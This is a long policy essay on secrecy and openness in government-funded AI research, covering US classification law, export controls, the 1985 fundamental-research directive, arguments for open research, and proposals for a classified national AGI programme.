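# Secrecy and openness in government-funded AI research and development

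## How governments keep research secret, and how they keep it open

Governments fund a large share of the world's scientific research, including some of the research behind artificial intelligence, and they have to decide who may read the results. They can publish the results, limit their circulation, or classify them. Classifying information means formally marking it as secret, so that anyone who passes it to a person without official permission to see it risks prosecution. The United States has the best documented rules of this kind, and most of the arguments about AI secrecy concern American programmes.

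Before 1940 the United States placed almost no limits on the exchange of scientific information, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter from a history and guide for people who classify documents at the Department of Energy. Companies guarded their trade secrets, and the armed services classified a little of their own work, with radar in the 1930s probably the first large project. In early 1940 a few physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany build an atomic weapon. Later that year the new National Defense Research Committee brought secrecy into the universities, whose scientists worked on radar and the proximity fuse (which sets off a shell near its target) under secrecy rules that were sometimes very strict. After the war the government kept funding science and classifying some of it.

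### Classification

The modern American system rests on the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order that President Barack Obama signed that December. The order was still in force in August 2025, the date of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office, part of the National Archives, audits how agencies handle secrets.

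An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold. The official must personally have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The subject must be on a fixed list, which includes weapons, intelligence, cryptology, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of important systems, and scientific or technological matters that bear on national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would likely do.

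The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could do to national security. Confidential means damage, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower.

For AI, the condition about ownership and control matters most. Under this order, an official ordinarily cannot classify a company's work on a model it trains with its own money on its own computers, however dangerous the model is, but can classify the same work if the company does it under a government contract.

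The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. When they classify something, they must choose a date or event for its declassification. If they cannot, they must set a limit of ten years, or up to 25 for sensitive material. Some secrets last longer because agencies can obtain exemptions from automatic declassification at 25, 50 and 75 years.

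Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the individual items do not, so a training set built wholly from public papers could in principle become secret. A leak does not lift classification, but an agency that has properly released information may reclassify it only if it can get the information back without drawing undue attention. An agency could not meet that condition for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once strangers had downloaded them.

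Very few officials can make the first decision to classify information. The Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 across 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024, of whom 694 could classify up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and four only up to Confidential. Most classified documents come from derivative classification, in which someone extracts or summarises material that is already classified. That person needs training but no authority to classify, and must carry over the sources' markings and the longest period of secrecy among them. Price (2017), in *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, reported the official counts for fiscal year 2016 as 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original.

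People who mark documents this way also work from classification guides, in which an agency lists the elements of a programme and the classification level of each. In a secret AI project, one line making "training methods" Secret would cover every engineer's notes, code and email on the subject. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides, from the Commerce and State departments and from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, and found fault with eight. Three lacked specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.

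### Clearance and compartments

To read classified material, a person needs a clearance (official permission given after a background check), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular item for work. Managers must establish that need before they start the clearance procedure, so a scientist cannot get cleared first and look for a project afterward. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal year 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, but the oversight office could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the bookkeeping.

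When officials think an ordinary clearance offers too little protection, they can add a compartment, a subdivision of classified work open only to people on its own list. A researcher who is not on the list has no access, even with a Top Secret clearance. The defence term for a project run this way is a special access programme. Unless the president decides otherwise, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of defense, state, energy and homeland security, or their principal deputies may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual rules for its level would not protect it. They must keep the list reasonably small and review the programme every year.

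Compartments also reduce the number of auditors who can examine a programme. An agency head may restrict access within the oversight office to its director and one colleague, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programmes.

### Secrecy that reaches private research

Two older legal tools apply to people who have never worked for the government. The stronger is Restricted Data, a category that Congress created for nuclear weapons information. The legal definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category.

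Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that ordinary information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, whereas Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a student produced it from library books. Anyone who communicates it with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so, faces a fine or prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance, and in 1979 a federal judge blocked one by a magazine.

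The Restricted Data category affects AI only where a model contains or can work out nuclear weapons information. Zhang and Henderson argue that if somebody could extract such information from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. With a closed model whose developer can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers that reveal the information would be. This argument is an analogy to one district court case that binds no other court, so it should carry limited weight. It does show how a law written for bomb designers could apply to a software company that never intended to work on nuclear weapons.

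Congress also has trouble cleaning up such categories once they exist. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, deals mostly with how the armed forces use nuclear weapons. In *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists called the category superfluous and a major obstacle to opening historical records, because reviewers must search old files for it before release and two departments must consent to removing anything from it. Congress has since added to the U.S. Code a power to move information from this category back into Restricted Data, but the category still exists.

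The other tool is the invention secrecy order, under which the government halts a patent application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. According to *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, the commissioner for patents must issue an order when the head of an interested agency judges that publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it each year. The mildest form lets the inventor use the technical data widely as long as no disclosure amounts to an unlawful export. A stricter form requires the inventor to treat the data like any other classified material, and a general order covers cases that fit neither. An inventor may petition the patent office to lift an order, and the office forwards the petition to the appropriate defence agency for decision. The office expects about five such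 petitions a year.

That is a small number compared with the 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, including 168 from the Navy and 113 from the Air Force. Some are "John Doe" orders, which apply to private citizens and businesses. The Federation considers these constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. It also found that the patent office had no record of a patent on any of the inventions released from secrecy in 2018.

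A secrecy order can apply only to an inventor who files for a patent, so an AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret will not receive one for that method.

### Restriction without classification

Agencies also hold a great deal of unclassified information that they do not want to circulate freely, such as personal records, companies' proprietary data, police files and security plans. They used to protect it under dozens of markings of their own. Since 2010 the government has been replacing these with a single label, controlled unclassified information. Reading it requires no clearance, but holders, including contractors, must store it safely and limit whom they send it to. Progress has been slow. By the end of fiscal year 2024, half the agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office tracks had finished a policy, and 41 per cent had secured their information systems.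 The National Archives, which houses the oversight office, had not finished its policy.

Export controls restrict research more tightly. They cover technical data as well as goods, so an American who sends a controlled design abroad may need a licence. An American who shows it to a foreign colleague in the United States may need one too, because regulators treat that as a "deemed export". The scope of the rules can change suddenly. COGR, an association of American research universities, complained that Congress had removed all satellites, including research satellites and related data, from the Commerce Department's control. At a university with many foreign doctoral students, a rule like that determines who can join a project.

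### The rule for open research

By the early 1980s some officials wanted to go further. The Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology, and in December 1982 the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered a review with the stated aim of creating a policy to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. A National Academy of Sciences panel had found that universities and open publication accounted for only a small part of the technology being lost. Nearly three years later President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which favored openness instead.

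US policy is to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, agencies are to control it through classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except where a statute provides for it.

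The directive's effect then depends on what counts as fundamental research. It defines the term as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", and contrasts it with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production. The test is whether such results are customarily published, regardless of how dangerous the subject is. A university group that studies how language models find flaws in software is doing fundamental research if groups like it ordinarily publish, while a company that does identical work and keeps the results for its own product is not.

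Scientists welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, called it a milestone in an argument that had run since 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved but warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes is certainly wide, since it covers export control law.

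A contract can also remove research from the directive's protection, even if nobody classifies the work. If a university accepts a defence contract to study how to train models on very little data, and the contract lets the sponsor veto publication, the work is no longer fundamental research because its results are not of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share. A clause that bars foreign staff has the same effect, according to *Fundamental Research* (2021), Stanford's guidance to its researchers. Research that loses this status becomes subject to deemed-export rules, so the professor may need a licence before a foreign student sees the data. Stanford traces all this to the directive, which mentions neither foreign staff nor exports but does define fundamental research.

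Under the 1985 directive, an agency may not restrict unclassified fundamental research, but if a university agrees to a restriction, the work no longer counts as fundamental research. The directive therefore protects a university mainly when it is willing to turn down contracts that contain restrictions. The Department of Defense has at least told its own buyers what the policy is. It attached the directive to *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memorandum to the military departments and defence agencies.

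### What a government can hide

Few secret programmes are secret all the way through. Officials can hide or disclose each of these separately:

- The programme's existence. In 1960 the United States did not acknowledge its flights over the Soviet Union, so the governing party's presidential candidate could not use what they had shown when his opponent alleged a "missile gap", as *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* recounts.
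- Its purpose. An agency may admit that it is renting a great deal of computing power and decline to say what for.
- Its budget. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51*, on intelligence spending for fiscal year 2026, the committee put the sums in a classified annex that has the force of law. Senators may read it and the public may not.
- Its methods, including algorithmic insights, which are ideas for training or running models better. A researcher can carry these out of the building in their head.
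- Its data. Some of it, such as intercepted messages, may be classified before anyone trains a model on it, and a model able to reproduce it would presumably inherit the markings.
- The weights. These are a file, and a thief who copies the file has the model.
- Its test results. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, President Donald Trump called for cooperation with industry on AI and cyber defence. The White House gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models.
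- Its accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission's needless secrecy about radioactive fallout from weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to cost it the public's trust, in the judgement of *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*.

An agency could publish a model's test results but keep its weights secret, or publish a method but withhold the data. Such partial disclosure is common, and much of the dispute over AI secrecy is about what to release.

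### Who does the work, and what companies already keep to themselves

Universities do government-funded AI research mostly on grants, under the 1985 directive. DARPA, part of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), runs no laboratories and pays others, from professors to arms manufacturers, on terms that vary by contract. The national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, belong to the Department of Energy, and their staff publish some of their research and do some of it in secret. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, sell the government access to their models and do contract work for it. Officials can classify the contract work, and the companies already keep their own research largely secret.

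That last fact has become much plainer during 2026. In April Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos Preview to the public because it could help hackers by finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* noted that no major language model had been delayed this way since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and suggested that companies might come to routinely keep their best models for internal use. By June the leading companies were settling on selective access, in which the developer picks the customers who may use its strongest cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2"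 that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), citing the company's risk report, said Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by late November both companies held models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house for good, or to train them at all. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so the details of the debate are hard to check, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Outsiders can check the proof but cannot use the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills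 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Trade secrecy of this sort has fewer rules than government classification. A company doesn't have to choose from an approved list of subjects, describe the damage that disclosure would cause or set an end date. Obama's ban on hiding error or embarrassment does not apply to companies, and no oversight office reviews their guides. Trade secrets also leak more easily, because engineers who change employers take algorithmic insights with them and usually risk a lawsuit, while an official who disclosed classified work would risk prison.

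When a government chooses not to classify frontier AI research, the company doing it usually still decides what to make public. A government that wants the results published has to require publication in the contract or fund the research at an institution that would publish them anyway.

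## The case for open research

Governments that leave research open usually expect openness to make them stronger. In a 1985 directive, the White House reasoned that American security depends on leadership in science, and that science needs a free exchange of ideas. Supporters of this view think a country gains more from publishing its research than its enemies gain from reading it.

Advocates of open research often treat three claims as one: that openness produces better technology, leads to better public decisions, and spreads the benefits more fairly. These claims need different evidence, and a policy can achieve one goal while failing at another.

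### Kantrowitz and the weapon of openness

The idea goes back to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Near the end of the Second World War, he urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to discuss the atomic bomb openly with other powers, so that treaties could prevent an arms race. He persuaded neither of them. Bohr thought secrecy suited dictatorships, but that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness".

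The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) borrowed the phrase for his essay *The Weapon of Openness*. According to Reason's profile of him, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, his experiments in the 1950s solved the problem of keeping missile warheads from burning up as they re-entered the atmosphere.

Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". His "weapon of openness" is the net gain from openness after subtracting whatever adversaries learn. He confined his argument to technology during a long peacetime rivalry, and accepted that surprise wins battles and that a navy should hide its submarines. He also warned that researchers like him start out biased because they are rewarded for publishing.

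Kantrowitz's account of why secrecy slows technology draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who described science as trial and the elimination of error. New ideas fare badly in any hierarchy, so an inventor usually has to win support outside it first, which is much harder in a secret project. Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle to correcting errors. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can fix without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people defend for reasons of money, politics or prestige. In open science a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a meeting, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the more powerful side usually wins.

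Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do the most harm to teams attempting large advances, because they have to invent things and notice their own mistakes. A team making a small, well-understood improvement can mostly follow its plan.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts organisations over time. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification already contained the ban on cover-ups that Obama's order repeats. Kantrowitz read the ban as a guide to how people abuse secrecy, and pointed out that it orders criminals not to conceal their crimes. When people in a secret organisation see colleagues get ahead by abusing secrecy and go unpunished, they copy them, and the rule becomes harder to enforce as the abuse becomes normal.

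Because this takes time, secrecy can work well at first. The scientific organisations that the United States created at the start of the Second World War were new, and their members may not have tolerated colleagues who used secrecy to advance themselves. Kantrowitz was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with a mature secrecy system.

Kantrowitz wanted the government to pay for cheap academic research alongside its classified programmes, on the same underlying science but run separately so that the researchers had no secrets to give away. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles. An attacker could defeat it with decoys that the defence could not tell from real warheads. He would have kept the design of any particular decoy secret, but he wanted public research on how to tell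 decoys from warheads, so that the country could judge whether the system would ever work.

Kantrowitz found support for this in cryptography. The National Security Agency had objected to open research on codes because a few academics, with no access to its secrets, might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. He reasoned that the agency must have believed that foreign secret programmes would miss things a small open one would find, and that the same could be true of America's secret programmes.

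### Do secret agencies decay?

The essay gives few examples, and its claim that secrecy steadily ruins organisations is the easiest part to attack. The National Security Agency has worked in secret since 1952, and some defence contractors have done so for about as long. If the claim is right, these organisations should have been much worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, and it isn't apparent that they were. The agency probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. An organisation that had been secret for so long should have had trouble producing work like that if Kantrowitz is right.

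Kantrowitz's defenders have two decent replies. The agencies' budgets also grew, which could have hidden a decline. Secret organisations can also conceal their failures and later advertise their successes, which makes their public record look better than their actual one. These replies explain why a decline would be hard to see, but they give no reason to believe it happened, and the burden of proof is on whoever asserts a trend. Kantrowitz partly conceded this when he told Reason that he would like to know the history of secrecy better so he could make a stronger case.

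The weaker claim that secrecy always deprives a project of some criticism and ideas still holds. If that loss grows over time, every secret programme will eventually reach a point where secrecy is no longer worthwhile, but if it stays roughly constant, a government could sensibly accept it for decades wherever concealment was worth more.

People who want a secret AI programme could even cite Kantrowitz. A classified project that started tomorrow, with staff from universities and AI companies, would resemble the wartime organisations for which he made an exception, so by his reasoning it might do well for several years. His argument is stronger against keeping such a project secret after the emergency has passed.

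Many private companies develop their products in secret and prosper, which is another difficulty for the case for openness. Kantrowitz did not address this directly, but his complaint about operations that escape both public scrutiny and the control of the marketplace suggests an answer. Customers expose a company's cherished errors by refusing to buy the product. That check disappears when a company keeps its best AI models for internal use.

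### Staying ahead

Seven years before the essay, a National Academy of Sciences panel had reached a similar conclusion after studying classified evidence, and the 1985 directive drew on its work. Officials had been stopping scientists from presenting papers, and in August 1982 the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego a few days before it opened. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. Its 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense. All had Secret clearance, and six received intelligence briefings at the highest levels.

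In *What price security?*, Corson reported that the panel found the Soviet Union was obtaining American technology through legal and illegal sales, third countries and espionage, and that some of the losses had damaged national security. The panel also found that open communication among scientists did not threaten the near-term military position. It unanimously recommended "security by accomplishment". Its report contrasted this with "security through secrecy", the strategy it attributed to people who wanted stricter controls (reprinted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

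The panel admitted that its approach would give new findings to adversaries. It accepted the risk because it believed that American industry and the armed forces could develop new technology fast enough to stay ahead. The argument depends on that belief, because a country that was slow to apply its own discoveries would get much less protection from publishing them.

Corson's panel did allow for some unclassified university research that might need limits, but only where a technology met all four of these conditions:

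- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or had both military and civilian uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with controls at least as secure.

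Even then, the government could only bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on the project and take 60 days to comment on manuscripts. Universities would keep the right to publish.

Much of today's AI research would easily pass the first two tests but would often fail the last, because Chinese laboratories publish capable models of their own. By the panel's reasoning, there is therefore a case for limits only where American researchers know something that nobody outside friendly countries does.

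Corson also described what happens when officials don't draw such lines. The Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies had become a 700-page book classified Secret, so people could be fined heavily under rules based on a document they were not allowed to read.

Scientific advisers have since taken the same position on foreign influence in universities. The university association AAU says that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that the benefits of openness and of talented foreign researchers were reasons not to close off areas of fundamental research.

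### Better technology

Some of the best evidence that openness improves technology comes from people who built weapons. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, convened a task force on secrecy whose members included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb. Some members leaned towards complete openness. The group agreed that this was impractical, but it thought the Pentagon could usefully cut the amount of scientific and technical information it classified by as much as 90 per cent. It favoured leaving research mostly open and keeping secrecy for the stages near design and production.

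The task force credited the 1946 decision to release wartime research with greatly increasing the American lead in microwave electronics and computers. Its expert members did not estimate what would have happened if the research had stayed secret, but their judgement deserves some weight because most of them had no professional reason to dislike classification.

The same argument reached military AI in October 2019, when Léveillé (2019), in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, proposed that the Pentagon publish its algorithms and datasets. Léveillé, then at the RAND Corporation, had spent nearly a decade on defence AI projects and had seen limits on outside collaboration hold the work back. (The article counts the internet among the Pentagon's former secrets, although ARPANET, the network it grew out of, was unclassified, which only helps the argument.)

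The proposal rested on what Léveillé called the "AI competition hypothesis", the idea that the best teams perform at about the same level. In a 2017 contest to recognise objects in images, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95 per cent accurate. In another contest, on fooling image classifiers, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75 and 78 per cent. If that pattern holds, an adversary who copies the Pentagon's algorithm gains little over what the public already has, while outsiders who attack the algorithm find its flaws early. The Pentagon could release part of a dataset, or an altered version, and keep the rest for its own tests. An adversary who copied the algorithm would still need suitable hardware and might have to change how its forces fight.

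This was a reasonable argument about the image classifiers of 2019. Léveillé could point out that two recent master's graduates had, within about six months, recreated a model similar to one OpenAI was withholding. But very few organisations could now train a frontier model from scratch. The proposal also applied only if the government was neither far ahead of the public field nor far behind it, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the proposal.

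Léveillé would still have kept secret how the Pentagon intended to use its algorithms. This approach might be good for the technology, but it would withhold the information citizens most need to judge a military AI programme.

### Better decisions

Kantrowitz's definition of openness concerns public decisions, and the evidence on this kind of openness is mostly single cases. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* describes one from 1912 and 1913, when the British navy chose a system for aiming its ships' guns. Officials kept the competing systems and the selection process secret, which was a major reason they picked an inferior system. The choice hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

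Kantrowitz tried to show the opposite effect in practice. In 1985 he held a public session at Dartmouth College in which four scientists, including a leading critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative, discussed the program's technical basis. They agreed on far more than expected and narrowed their remaining disputes to specific questions. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one meeting. Governments did not adopt the method, and a few years later Kantrowitz said the idea was almost completely in limbo.

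In November 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The most developed case for open AI research came afterwards, in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in which Chessen and Craig Martell, the latter a former chief AI officer at the Pentagon, preferred the Apollo programme as a model. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one device, while Apollo was public and civilian, and produced technology with many uses. Each project cost about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, equivalent to about $100 billion now.

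They argued that a secret programme would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI in general. They cited nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubted that America would win a closed race to build the largest systems, since China is very good at building power plants and data centres. They said an open programme could instead fund safety research and neglected technical approaches, and help small businesses use AI.

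Chessen and Martell make a good case about trust, but their comparison of the Manhattan Project and Apollo can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the projects also differed in purpose and the Manhattan Project took place during a world war. The Manhattan Project also succeeded in building a bomb in secret. Their proposed Apollo programme for AI would not be entirely open either, because they describe expensive models as national assets that need protection from theft.

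### Fairer distribution

The distribution argument is that openness lets more people use a technology and stops a few owners from controlling it. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) made this American policy, at least on paper. The administration favoured open-weight models because start-ups could use them without depending on one supplier, organisations could run them without sending sensitive data to a vendor, and academics needed the weights for rigorous experiments. It also hoped American models would become global standards, which would give them "geostrategic value".

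The plan let developers decide whether to release their models. Its recommendations dealt mainly with access to computing power, which people need to use large models even when the weights are free. The US government went further in one respect for research it funds, saying that researchers should have to disclose the datasets that AI models use in their research, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive.

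Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the plan's support for open-sourcing as unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The policy was still uneven a year later. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a planned voluntary review of advanced models would exempt the cheaper open ones. Two weeks later, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies.

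Supporters outside government disagree about how open research should be. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is more dangerous than any security risk from open models. This is persuasive for models that do roughly what other public models already do, but much less so for one as useful to hackers as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, because nobody can recall weights after release.

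The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese models as the global default for developers who want access to model weights, partly because American companies release theirs unpredictably. It proposes protecting American companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, in exchange for publishing capable models on a schedule after independent risk evaluations. The institute concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

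In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the government should take over the two companies if they failed in the financial markets. Public laboratories would develop the models under the oversight of Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders hoped the most important models could then become "open, transparent and responsive to the demands of the public". They pointed to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already run public AI laboratories.

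Public ownership might well distribute the benefits more fairly, but it does not guarantee publication. Los Alamos is a public laboratory, and it does a great deal of secret work. Congress would have to write openness into the new laboratories' charters and then resist pressure for secrecy from the security agencies when the models became useful to those agencies.

### What would count against the case

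The strongest evidence against the claim about technology would be a secret group that built a large lead over the public field and kept it for years. Léveillé suggested testing for this by tracking scores on standard benchmarks or by holding contests. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind those of the leading companies, which fits the idea that competing models perform at similar levels. But benchmark scores cover mainly models that outsiders can use. If Anthropic and OpenAI hold models as far ahead of their products as their employees told reporters in November 2026, public scores understate the gap, and publishing the methods behind those models would give away a great deal. A lead held by an organisation that had been secret for decades would count especially strongly against Kantrowitz's argument, because he already allowed that new secret organisations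 can do well.

Corson's panel would be wrong if a rival applied published American research faster than Americans did. The Soviet Union was a fairly easy test of the panel's argument, and China is a harder one. Chessen and Martell cite China's speed at building infrastructure as an argument against a closed race, but a country that builds faster can also benefit more from research published elsewhere.

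The claim about decisions would be weaker if secret programmes caught the errors they were attached to about as often as open ones did, perhaps by using rival teams or outside scientists with security clearances. Historians can check this only after governments open the files, which may take decades.

Openly released models could also help attackers sooner than they help defenders. Kantrowitz weighed gains against losses over a long rivalry, in which a country can recover from giving something away. That reasoning fails if a single release lets a small group do irreversible damage. He did foresee part of the problem in 1989, when he listed AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology among the technologies whose military uses might compare with nuclear weapons. He concluded that living with them would take much more openness, and cited as precedent the satellites and arms control treaties that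 helped the world live with the bomb. Those let governments watch each other's arsenals, but they offer little guidance on a model that anyone can copy.

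## The case for a classified national programme

Some people who expect AI to become far more powerful want the United States to do the most advanced work in secret and under government direction, as it did with the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI, whose security he had criticised, had fired him for allegedly leaking information. That November, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2025, Harris and Harris (2025) tried to work out how such a programme could succeed in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including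 AI researchers, intelligence officers, data centre builders and former special forces soldiers.

The full argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will decide the military balance between the great powers.
2. Rival states, above all China, will steal it.
3. Private companies cannot stop a determined state.
4. Only a government can supply the secure sites, vetting and counter-intelligence that would stop one.
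5. The most advanced work must therefore move into a closed government programme.

The whole case depends on the claim about military power, which has the weakest support. Aschenbrenner defends it at most length. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thought a lead of a few months might decide a war. He supports this with a comparison to the atomic bomb and with scenarios such as swarms of stealthy drones destroying a country's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The commission gave almost no reasons. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, could find the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in its report of nearly 800 pages, and suspected that somebody had inserted the idea to see how the public would react. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence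 "threadbare". The commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex, so it may have had better reasons than it printed. It also added political weight to the case, since all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

Harris and Harris make the best case that China will steal the technology. They cite a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and state-backed Chinese hackers who got a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data on its cloud servers. Researchers at the leading companies told them that a single algorithmic insight can make training a frontier model ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes, which helps explain why theft would be so valuable. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights,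 and said that managers left both unfixed for months.

Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and people who have worked in counter-intelligence have a professional reason to expect spies. Harris and Harris's claim that we should assume China already knows every algorithmic secret in the American companies is an assessment, and they admit they have no specific information about which Chinese firms received the secrets.

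Advocates of a classified programme have more evidence that companies have failed to protect themselves than that companies cannot. Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, one of whom estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of it. The head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, but cheap additions to the building would block the simplest version of the attack. A former OpenAI researcher blamed incentives, guessing that executives expected only a light punishment for bad security and feared that better security would make them lose the race. If he is right, companies might do much better under a law with real penalties. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's main intelligence service. He may be right about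 that extreme case, but he gives little argument for it.

Harris and Harris show that companies depend on the state for intelligence about threats and for the classified standards that keep spies from reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Companies also can't run offensive operations against foreign spies, which Harris and Harris think a national project would need from its first day. But in interviews, their sources called the process for Top Secret clearances too slow and said it missed information that anyone can buy, and Harris and Harris concluded that well-chosen private firms could vet people better and much faster. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day.

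Aschenbrenner gives the best defence of a government programme over government help for companies, and it rests more on who should be in command than on the threat of spying. He argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive should not control it, just as Elon Musk should not command the nuclear arsenal. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he says, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a good argument for public control, but Congress could also control a programme that published its research, or it could regulate the companies. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week.

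Harris and Harris recommend several measures whether or not the government adopts the full programme, including regular threat briefings for AI companies, quicker declassification of warnings, attack tests by former special operators and American-made parts for data centres. A reader could accept everything they say about theft and support only these measures. They also say that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its training more than ten times as efficient with three simple techniques, and no amount of American security would have prevented that.

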